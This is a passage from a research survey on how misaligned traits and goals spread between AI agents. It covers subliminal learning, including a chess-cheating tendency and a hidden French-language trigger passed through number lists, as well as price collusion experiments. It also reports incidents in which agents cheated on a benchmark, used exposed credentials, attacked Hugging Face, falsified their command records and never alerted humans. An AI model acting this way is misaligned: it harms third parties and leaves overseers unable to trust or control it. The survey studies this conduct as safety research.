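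In the most striking case, a Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral model. Even in Qwen, it was sometimes reversed. Students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Lists of chess moves also passed on preferences, though generally less strongly than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight further tasks.

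A teacher's number lists look innocent to people, and a simple classifier trained to tell them from ordinary lists did barely better than guessing. The lists can still carry a statistical trace in how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random, matching only how often the teacher used each one. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, where the order of the numbers, or their fit with the prompt, must matter more.

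In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a tendency to cheat from one model to another, rather than a harmless preference for an animal. The teacher was a Qwen model steered to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the board position, against an engine it could not beat honestly. Students trained on lists of numbers from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating tendency.

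These students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens at each position, which gave them more information than the numbers alone. Such information also helped in another experiment, where a teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its probabilities answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on others. A student trained only on the written numbers reached at most 17%, and needed 50 times as many lists to do so.

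### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student model that imitates its teacher on any text becomes more like the teacher in other ways too. The main condition is that both models start from the same weights.

A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0, can illustrate the idea. The network's number output is *a* + 3*b*, and its preference for owls is 2*a* + *b*. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves its weights in the direction that increases that preference fastest, say to *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1. This raises its preference for owls to 0.5 and also raises its number output to 0.5, although the training did not target the number output.

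The student trains only to match that number output. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. Those effects are in a ratio of 1 to 3, so the student ends up at *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.15. As a side effect, its liking for owls rises to 0.25, half the teacher's.

Suppose the student is a different network, whose number output is *a* − 3*b*. To produce 0.5, it moves to *a* = 0.05 and *b* = −0.15, and its liking for owls falls to −0.05. It matches the teacher's numbers just as well but has moved away from the trait.

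In general, let Δ be the teacher's small change in weights, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs shift by JΔ. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate of η, the student's first training step is ηJᵀJΔ, so

Δ · (student's step) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher's change was a single step of training on the trait, the student's step can't make the student worse at the trait either. If the two start from different weights, the student's J differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds.

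Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend this reasoning to longer training, using an experiment with handwritten digits. The teacher learns to recognise digits, but its network also has spare outputs that this training doesn't use. The student learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. It then recognises digits much better than chance, though it never trained on any.

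The proof doesn't quite cover the owl experiment, because an instruction to love owls changes the teacher's context, not its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help fill this gap in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that such an instruction shifts the model's internal activity in roughly one direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote its lists, nearly all the effect disappeared.

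A single direction is probably only part of the mechanism. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, and its answers to unrelated requests raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best single direction they could find raised it only to 48.8%.

### Failures to replicate

Nief, Fu and colleagues make the main sceptical argument in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA saves compute by training a small add-on to a model's original weights and leaving the weights themselves unchanged. They found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1.

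In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) correct part of this. When they chose the best learning rate for each size of add-on, the effect fell steadily as the add-on grew. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one whose weights were all trained. Training all the weights can also pass on a trait, but it takes far more data. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too strong, although it clearly depends on choices that developers make for other reasons.

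Nief's other finding has held up better and poses a bigger problem for testing models. Students trained under a standing instruction that called them ChatGPT named wolves in up to 97.9% of answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called them Qwen. A test whose standing instruction differs from the one used in training could therefore miss the trait entirely.

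### Transfer between model families

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers when the teacher and student came from different base models. Dubiński and colleagues report the same for letter counting. A Nemotron student of a Qwen teacher scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared starting weights.

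Tang and colleagues have the best evidence against a strict requirement. They trained thousands of students and varied what each had in common with its teacher. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. The 14% is more than chance would explain, but the effect is faint, and the strongest transfer between different models often appeared only after training that also damaged the Pythia students' command of language. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between base models.

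Transfer between families is stronger when the teacher writes ordinary prose. In work by Draganov and colleagues, a teacher with a fondness for a subject such as Catholicism answered everyday requests, and a filter removed every mention of that subject. The answers still passed the bias between families such as Gemma and GPT. But such text may still be related to the trait. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) averaged vectors representing the meaning of all the answers in a dataset, subtracted the average for answers from unbiased models, and listed the 20 terms nearest to the result. When they had an unbiased copy of the teacher to compare with, a term related to the bias appeared in 97% of cases, with false alarms in 7%. Without one, a related term appeared in 57%. A student from another family could be learning from the same faint hints,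 which would not require it to share the teacher's starting point.

### Influence without training

Subliminal learning mostly happens before agents interact, but subliminal prompting needs only text in the context. Zur and colleagues found that telling a model to love a particular number can make it more likely to name a particular animal, without changing its weights. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) shows that many weak, irrelevant details in a prompt can add up to a large change in a model's answer. Some of these combinations also work on models they weren't designed for.

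Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether such a bias can spread between agents. They tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a Qwen model to see which ones most increased its liking for a given animal. For lions, one of these was 613. They then connected six copies of the model in two kinds of network. They instructed the first copy to love the chosen number and asked it to spread that love, and gave the others ordinary instructions. In one network, messages passed down a chain from the first agent to the last, and in the other, they then travelled back to the first.

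After each of 20 conversations, the researchers showed every agent its own messages again and asked for its favourite animal 200 times. They discarded the runs in which an agent had mentioned the target animal, which made up less than 1% of the total. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random numbers. They needed this control because the first agent named lions about 21 times as often as usual even when its number was random.

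The table compares how often agents in the one-way chain named the target animal after discussing a chosen number and after discussing a random one. Each figure is the first rate divided by the second, averaged over ten chosen numbers.

| Steps from the first agent | Lion | Median of ten animals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
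| 5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The bias weakens quickly but doesn't always vanish. At the fifth step, the difference from random numbers was still statistically significant for three of the ten animals. The two-way network gave similar results. Weckbecker and colleagues emphasise larger figures, such as a 6.3-fold increase in lion answers from the last agent, but these compare the most effective of the ten chosen numbers with the average random one. Selecting the best of ten can exaggerate the effect, because some of that number's advantage may be luck.

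They also tested three agents on 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. This time they chose ten numbers that made the model more accurate and ten that made it less accurate.

| Agent | Accuracy after "truthful" numbers | Accuracy after "deceitful" numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 71.8% | 70.8% |
| Second | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| Third | 74.2% | 73.8% |

The gap is statistically significant for every agent, but for the third agent it is about three questions. A model with neutral instructions and no conversation scored 78.7%, so chatting about any number lowered accuracy far more than the choice of number did. The term "viral misalignment" in the original subtitle of *Thought Virus* is hard to justify for a difference this small. The conference version has the more modest subtitle "Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems".

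### Whether this is imitation

Both effects count as contagion but not conformity, because the receiving model never sees another model express the preference. An agent's cheat can be traced to the code it copied, but no comparable example shows where a student of the owl-loving teacher got its preference.

The student imitates the way its teacher writes numbers and picks up the trait as a by-product, which makes the result less exact than copying. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that students often picked up preferences similar to the teacher's. Sometimes a related preference grew more than the one the teacher had. Together with the Qwen students that came to like elephants less, this suggests that the number lists push a student in a general direction rather than towards one exact preference.

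In *Thought Virus*, the agents tell each other how much they like the number 613, and anyone reading their messages can see this. Only the last step is hidden, when each agent's weights turn a liking for 613 into a liking for lions. The lion bias may therefore fade simply because agents further down the chain talk less about the number. Weckbecker and colleagues did see some agents fail to mention the number. They expect an agent built on a different model to pass it on without acquiring the same bias.

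Subliminal learning also complicates the test for contagion. When an investigator restarts an agent without another agent's file, the file's influence disappears, but traits acquired in training remain. Two students of the same teacher would behave alike in every rerun, so the test would miss the teacher's influence and they would appear merely similar. To detect that influence, the investigator would have to repeat the training with data from a different teacher.

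### Hidden and open transmission compared

The agents in the mind virus experiments spread goals by arguing for them openly. The table compares that with the two hidden routes.

| | Training on unrelated text | Prompting with unrelated text | Open persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to a reader | Nothing suspicious | A liking for a number, but not the resulting bias | The goal and the arguments for it |
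| Strength | From nothing to most answers | Large for some animals, tiny for truthfulness | High in some models, low in others |
| Need for similar models | Strong effects usually need the same starting model | The number works only on certain models | None, if the reader is receptive |
| Effect of distance | Students usually end up weaker than their teachers | Fades within a few steps | Roughly steady after the first meeting |

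Open persuasion probably lasts longer than a hidden bias because each agent restates the goal. An agent that adopts a goal can write new arguments for it and save them for later, so the next agent receives a message about as strong as the first. Agents don't restate a hidden bias, so it can weaken each time it is passed on. If students that answered in French 23.5% of the time became teachers, and their own students lost the same proportion again, the rate would drop to about 6%.

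Persuasion is also easier to stop because it is open. A warning was enough in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, and a filter can search messages for a stated goal. When a student model trains on numbers, the data contain no claim to doubt. However, its developers choose which model generates the data, and using one from another family would remove most of the effect.

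## The Hugging Face attack and Moltbook as evidence from outside experiments

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose what the agents would read. Between May and July 2026, without anyone planning it, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart built a message board, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misalignment that contributed to these events. If that is right, the attack was a case of goal contagion outside an experiment.

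### From a note to an attack

On 12 May, an agent in a training run lacked a file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. It left the note in a store of software packages that many separate runs shared. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the store after an outage, which erased the messages, and then resumed its security tests.

The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these impossible tasks posted a request for help in the rebuilt store.

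By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the new board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

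The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark. Within hours they worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking into anything, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject strings obtained this way. Many joined the attack hoping to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the agents could have submitted their strings on the first day and passed.

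### Signs of imitation

One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is the plainest statement of conformity in the published reasoning. But the agent also gives the impossibility of the task as a reason, which would apply just as well if it had no peers.

The attack also seems to have spread by imitation. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and another reproduced it and posted the method. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

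Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives, sometimes several per agent, that 100 agents expressed when they joined during the busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and only 21 spoke of helping their peers or the group. No label covered joining because others had joined. Agents may rarely have given that reason, or the labelling model may not have looked for it. The investigators had no time to check the labels, and they found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

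Agents also asked each other what was allowed, and the replies could restrain an agent or encourage it. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. In a case that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover those systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Sometimes asking was a formality, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then treated their silence as approval.

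No agent reported the attack to a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting someone, but none of them tried. The reasons they gave were more mundane than conformity. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that it had no user to tell. We can't attribute the silence to peer influence without knowing how often an agent that made the same discovery alone would report it.

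Seeing peers attack was not enough to make every agent join, and some refused. One read that others were gaining control of Hugging Face's servers and concluded: "clearly unethical. We won't."

### Copied habits and repeated inventions

The board's history contains both copying and independent invention. The agent that started the July board did so without knowing that others had been using a different one for about five hours. When replies arrived, it wrongly concluded that many agents had "simultaneously discovered messaging", although its own messages had given them the idea.

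Someone who counted mailboxes without reading the agents' reasoning might make the opposite mistake and trace them all to the first one. On 9 July, an agent created and announced a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent made its own mailbox and described this in its reasoning as a new convention. Wijk and colleagues believe it had the idea independently. The first clear case of copying they found came about eight hours after that, when an agent inspected a third agent's mailbox and decided to follow the same pattern.

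Being the first to have an idea did little to help it spread. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify the record of their own commands before another agent's method spread. That agent had posted code that others could run, which the earlier agents apparently had not done. About 7% of the agents in the transcripts eventually falsified some part of their record, mostly in small tests.

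### Four explanations and what they predict

Imitation is one of at least four explanations for why the attack spread. They can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Seeing peers attack makes an agent more willing to attack, even if it learns no new method |
| Selection | The agents on the board would have misbehaved about as much without it |
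| Ability | Agents join when a working method becomes available, whether or not peers have used it |
| Trained deference | Agents obey peers even at a cost to their own task, and models without training in teamwork do so less |

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson makes the case for selection, pointing out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Figures from OpenAI support this. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

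Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so they can't have differed much in character. They joined the board mostly because of their situation. Agents were more likely to take part if they had a hard task and a large budget for reasoning. Some agents had also misused Hugging Face accounts before the July board existed, so they didn't need its encouragement to use other people's credentials. In May, an agent looking for a missing file used a login token that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed.

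Selection explains who was on the board better than it explains when they attacked. The figure of over 90% covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so it can't be due to new arrivals that were more inclined to cheat. These agents were already cheating on their tests, but most turned to Hugging Face only on 11 July.

The ability explanation fits that timing well. The day before, some agents had tried to open Hugging Face accounts and requested access to private datasets, mostly without success. They were interested but lacked the means until the method was posted. Methods could also pass between agents that never met, without any persuasion. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of OpenAI's package store.

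But the posts that supplied the method also showed that peers were already using it. Vaid was able to separate these two influences by changing the label on a teammate's cheat. Nobody varied what the agents on the board saw, so the jump to 90% could be due to imitation, greater ability or both.

### Obedience and sacrifice

OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them through an official tool. It believes that agents generalised from this training to improvised channels. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that the most serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during it. This is good evidence that the habit of contacting other agents developed in training, but it doesn't show that the same training caused agents to obey them.

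The best evidence for deference comes from agents that took risks for the group. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own test but would help the others learn about the grader. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried that taking part would forfeit its chance of passing. After others urged it to take part, it agreed, reasoning that its chances were "maybe already near zero". Another agent wrote, "We should obey collective."

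Deference probably explains some of these volunteers' decisions but not most of the growth. Many believed that they had already spoiled their own result by seeing the secret string too early, so they gave up little by volunteering. Others backed out. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting its work because it thought the risk to its task was too high. Agents also ignored requests to pause, and only a quarter of the 100 agents in the motive study had joined because of an assignment or a division of labour.

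The volunteers are also the strongest candidates for goal contagion. They worked for the group with nothing to gain, so they were acting on an objective they didn't have before they found the board. Agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass their own tests had adopted only a new method, or at most a new intermediate aim. One of the agents quoted by OpenAI noticed such a shift: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." But the volunteers may already have been generally willing to help other agents, and the board may only have given them an opportunity to do so.

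### A test that would separate them

OpenAI has the agents' transcripts, so in principle it could restart some of the agents from just before they found the board, in a sealed copy of the test. One group would see the original messages. A second would see the method with no sign that anyone had used it, and a third would see reports of the attack with every useful detail removed. If the second group tried to attack as often as the first, the ability they gained from the method would be enough to explain the spread. If the third group started looking for its own way into Hugging Face, that would be evidence of imitation. A fourth group could get a direct order from a peer, to test whether agents defer to each other.

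The main obstacle to testing is that OpenAI has deactivated the internal model and restricted access to its weights. Wijk and colleagues could not run it either. GPT-5.6 Sol is available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents and may respond differently. Testing the role of multi-agent training is even harder because it would require a similar model without that training. The independent investigation did not cover training, so the evidence for its role comes from OpenAI's own analysis.

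### Mythos 5 in British tests

A second incident suggests that models from companies other than OpenAI also improvise ways to coordinate. According to Anderson's summary, the UK AI Security Institute announced in August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack during cybersecurity testing by pressuring an open-source software maintainer. Instances of the model had also coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories, and had used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

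This is reasonable evidence that separate runs can influence one another through a public website, even if nobody gives the agents a way to talk. It is much weaker evidence of imitation, because an agent that uses an account it finds has gained a resource and may have been just as willing to misbehave before. Anderson thinks selection could also play a part, since these agents may have been misbehaving before they found each other's work.

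Comparing the two companies could eventually help test the training explanation. If Anthropic's model had no training in working with subagents, the incident would show that such training isn't necessary for this kind of coordination. Anderson suspects that Anthropic trains its models this way but has no confirmation. For now, the incident fits every explanation in the table.

### Little sign of spread on Moltbook

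Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that connected tens of thousands of them at its peak. It should have been an ideal place for goals to spread if agents easily took them up from strangers. Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose mind viruses had spread through small teams and chains of agents, looked for similar messages on Moltbook. They found several attempts to start a mind virus, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

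They also failed to produce such spread themselves. They built a local imitation of the site and tried to evolve messages that would pass from agent to agent through posts, using the procedure that had worked for direct messages. Agents again distrusted what they read on a social network, and unrelated posts weakened the message's effect. When a post persuaded its first reader, that agent's own posts contained so little of the message that they never persuaded another agent.

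Only one version had moderate success, and only with Gemini 3 Flash. It relied partly on ordinary malicious software. Agents needed to be persuaded only to run an installation script, which then overwrote their standing instructions with the message.

The search of Moltbook was for messages that make their readers pass them on, so it could have missed agents that changed an opinion or picked up a habit without telling anyone. Passing a message on also matters less on a site where any agent can read any post. As Papadopoulos and colleagues note, someone who wanted to spread a goal there might do better to flood the site with automated posts. A single source could then influence many agents directly without any of them passing the message on, and the search could have missed that too.

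Even so, the agents that found OpenAI's board were mostly copies of one model with the same problem. They already wanted a way past the grader, so a message there could help them immediately. A mind virus on Moltbook had to give its readers a new aim and also get them to recruit others. This difference suggests that methods that serve agents' existing aims spread much more easily than new aims do.

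The two cases differ in too many ways to establish that the attack spread mainly because the agents shared a need for a way to cheat. Researchers could test this by showing the July messages to agents whose tasks were solvable. If those agents joined the attack as readily as the others had, the shared need could not be the main reason it spread.

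## Collusion and other group misconduct

The agents behind the Hugging Face attack coordinated through messages. Sellers can keep prices high without messages because each can see what the others charge. This makes markets a convenient place to study collusion, which is coordination between agents for their own benefit and against the rules or the interests of others.

### How sellers arrive at the same price

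Suppose two shops buy a product for 10 and both sell it for 15. This is parallel behaviour if each would charge 15 whatever the other did. For example, they may both add half the wholesale cost, or use the same model, which gives both the same price. In tacit collusion, each shop keeps its price up because it expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting its own price, though they never discuss this. In an explicit agreement, they promise each other not to go below 15.

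Customers pay 15 in every case, but antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Economists often define collusion more broadly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) count as collusion any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without people designing them to do so. Even parallel behaviour can qualify under that definition.

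### A pricing game with a wholesale cost of 10

Two sellers, A and B, offer the same product, which costs them 10 per unit. Every day, 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, as long as its price is no more than 20. If the prices are equal, the customers split evenly. Prices are whole numbers.

At a price of 20, each seller earns 50 × 10 = 500 a day. If A cuts its price to 19 and B doesn't react, A gets all 100 customers and earns 900. Undercutting by 1 raises a seller's profit in the same way at every price above 12, so competition should bring the price down to 11 or 12.

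Now suppose B simply copies A's price, and does so after only 5 of the day's customers have bought. If A cuts from 20 to 19, it sells to those 5 customers and to half of the other 95:

profit after the cut = (5 + 47.5) × 9 = 472.5

That is less than 500, so A leaves its price at 20. Copying can also raise a low price. If both sellers charge 11, each earns 50. If A raises its price to 12, it loses the first 5 customers, but B then follows and A earns 47.5 × 2 = 95. Each further increase also raises A's profit, until the price reaches 20. This can happen even if B knows nothing about profits and A responds only to its own.

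If B copies A's price a day late, A can exploit the delay by charging 19, 18 and 17 on successive days, then going back to 20 and selling nothing for a day. Its profits of 900, 800, 700 and 0 average 600, compared with 500 at a steady 20. Customers still pay between 17 and 19. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in some mixed markets, where a language model agent set a high price and regularly undercut it to win customers.

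The threat of a price war can also support a high price. Suppose both sellers charge 20 until one of them cuts, and 11 forever after that. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the standard condition for this to hold, where patience is the value of tomorrow's profit as a share of today's:

minimum patience = (profit from cutting − profit at the high price) / (profit from cutting − profit in the price war)

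In the example, the minimum is (900 − 500) / (900 − 50), or 0.47. With eight sellers, each earns 125 at the high price and 12.5 in the price war, so the minimum rises to 0.87. Collusion should therefore be harder to maintain in larger groups.

### Markets run by language models

Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit and could see the other's past prices but couldn't send messages. The product cost 1.00 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price. When their instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, they charged less, but still more than 1.47. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and its prices averaged 1.79.

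In August 2026, Anthropic described markets in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. Without a direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

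The agreement in the private channel is clear evidence of explicit collusion. The price matching is weaker evidence of tacit collusion, because competitive sellers match prices too. In the game above, two competing sellers could both charge exactly 11. To judge whether the matching was collusive, we would need to know how far the matched price was above the wholesale cost, which Anthropic doesn't report.

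Keppo and colleagues tested how the number of sellers affects prices, using a DeepSeek reasoning model. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages all use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers join. Lee puts it at 1.33 for four sellers in a market with the same parameters, and the same formula gives about 1.31 for five. Prices were about 23% above these lower competitive levels with four sellers and 16% with five. More sellers still weakened collusion, but much less than it appears from the published percentages.

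### Imitation or separate profit-seeking

Agents sometimes set identical prices without influencing each other. Lee ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before any of them had seen a rival's price. In 4 of 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed at 3.00. The most profitable shared price was 2.05, and at 3.00 each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. An outsider might still mistake this for a successful cartel, and the agents described it in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

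Two copies of a much simpler program can also keep prices high when each learns only from its own profits. Bichler and colleagues found that two copies of UCB, a learning algorithm that favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried, kept prices near the maximum. Presumably the copies often changed prices in step, so neither learned how much it could gain by undercutting the other.

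Copying seems to matter most while a market is settling. In rounds 2 to 30 of Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers moved their prices about 41% of the way to their cheapest rival's, compared with 5% later. Fish and colleagues measured how agents reacted to each other only after the first 100 rounds, and found that a 10-cent rise in one agent's price went with a rise of 1 cent or less in the other's next price.

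The threat of retaliation doesn't fully explain the settled prices either. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a seller, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Prices stayed high partly because the agents had mostly stopped reacting.

The GPT-5 nano sellers came closest to pure imitation, and they did badly. Lee reports that their plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to keep their prices near their rivals'. In 14 of the 20 markets with only these sellers, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, and in two they fell below cost. Copying can keep sellers' prices close together, but sellers need something else to reach a profitable price.

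Several experiments suggest that agents collude because they pursue profit, rather than because they copy each other. Keppo's two sellers reached prices 22% above the competitive level when instructed to value future profits. When instructed to care only about the current round, they ended at the competitive price, although they could see and copy each other's prices just as easily. In *Position* (2026), a paper on collusion between reasoning agents, the sellers started within five cents of the competitive price, so they had no high price to copy at first, but they still came to collude. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market by specialising in different products, which is the opposite of copying.

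Fish and colleagues also changed the agents' reasoning directly. They reset a market to an earlier round and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. That agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. Concern about a price war therefore contributes to high prices, though the effect of a single sentence was small.

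Hiding prices is of limited use as a test because both explanations predict a smaller increase. When one of Keppo's two patient sellers could not see the other's prices, the increase fell from 22% to 7%. A seller that can't see its rival's price can't copy it or tell whether the rival has cut it.

A scripted rival would separate the explanations better. In the game with a wholesale cost of 10, a researcher could let two agents settle at a price of 20, then replace one with a program that ignores the other's price. The explanations predict different prices once the remaining agent has had enough rounds to notice that its rival no longer responds.

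| Scripted rival's behaviour | Parallel behaviour | Copying | Profit-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Always charges 15 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Always charges 25, more than customers will pay | 20 | 25 | 20 |

Following a rival to a price of 25 would be strong evidence of imitation, because an agent that does so loses every customer. Existing experiments suggest that pursuing profit usually raises prices and that imitation helps sellers settle on the same price, but they don't show how much each contributes.

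### Collusion in long interactions

Collusion may also persist because agents copy their own past behaviour. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that repeatedly checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs never fit through the 200-character message channel, so the agents should have rejected everything. A reward for judging the work correctly gave them an incentive to accept a summary instead. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted.

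Cahyono saved 15 pairs of agents for each of three models once both agents had accepted twice, then resumed each pair under different conditions. After a notice that rewards had stopped, both agents still accepted in 56% of episodes for GPT-6 Luna, 97% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Cahyono erased both agents' memories as rewards stopped, collusion ended in every pair. The agents' record of earlier episodes was therefore enough to sustain collusion without a reward, much as Vaid's coding agents reused cheats that they took to be their own.

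Replacing one agent with a newcomer tests whether its partner passes the habit on. Without the reward, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, but no newcomer ever did. With the reward, collusion often returned, and for GPT-6 Luna and Gemini it returned more often than between two new agents. That could happen without any contagion, because only one agent still had to start accepting. The better measure is how often the newcomer accepted:

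| Model | Newcomer with a colluding partner | Two new agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 22% |

Only Gemini's difference was statistically significant. For the other two models, the reward explains the newcomer's behaviour about as well as the partner does.

"Collusion" is also a strong word for what these agents did. They faced a rule that nobody could follow, and a good summary is some evidence that the work is sound. When Cahyono later allowed complete logs and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had come to rely on summaries, but they weren't covering for their partners.

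### Organisations that split up a task

A group can also misbehave when its members neither copy each other nor agree to break a rule. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, may be an example. Its teams of agents found more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did. The study used 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting projects based on cases brought by US regulators, and two were software projects. The researchers mainly tested Claude Opus 4.1, and mostly measured ethics by how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

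In a summary of the study, Shen and colleagues describe a project in which a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending. It proposed financial health programmes instead, and scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that would refinance automatically. It scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

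Single agents refused more projects than teams did, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consulting projects. People who rated a sample of the proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

Based on the transcripts, Shen and colleagues suggest that one cause was that managers divided the work into narrow jobs, so an agent that only had to search the web or project revenue didn't consider whether the whole plan was ethical.

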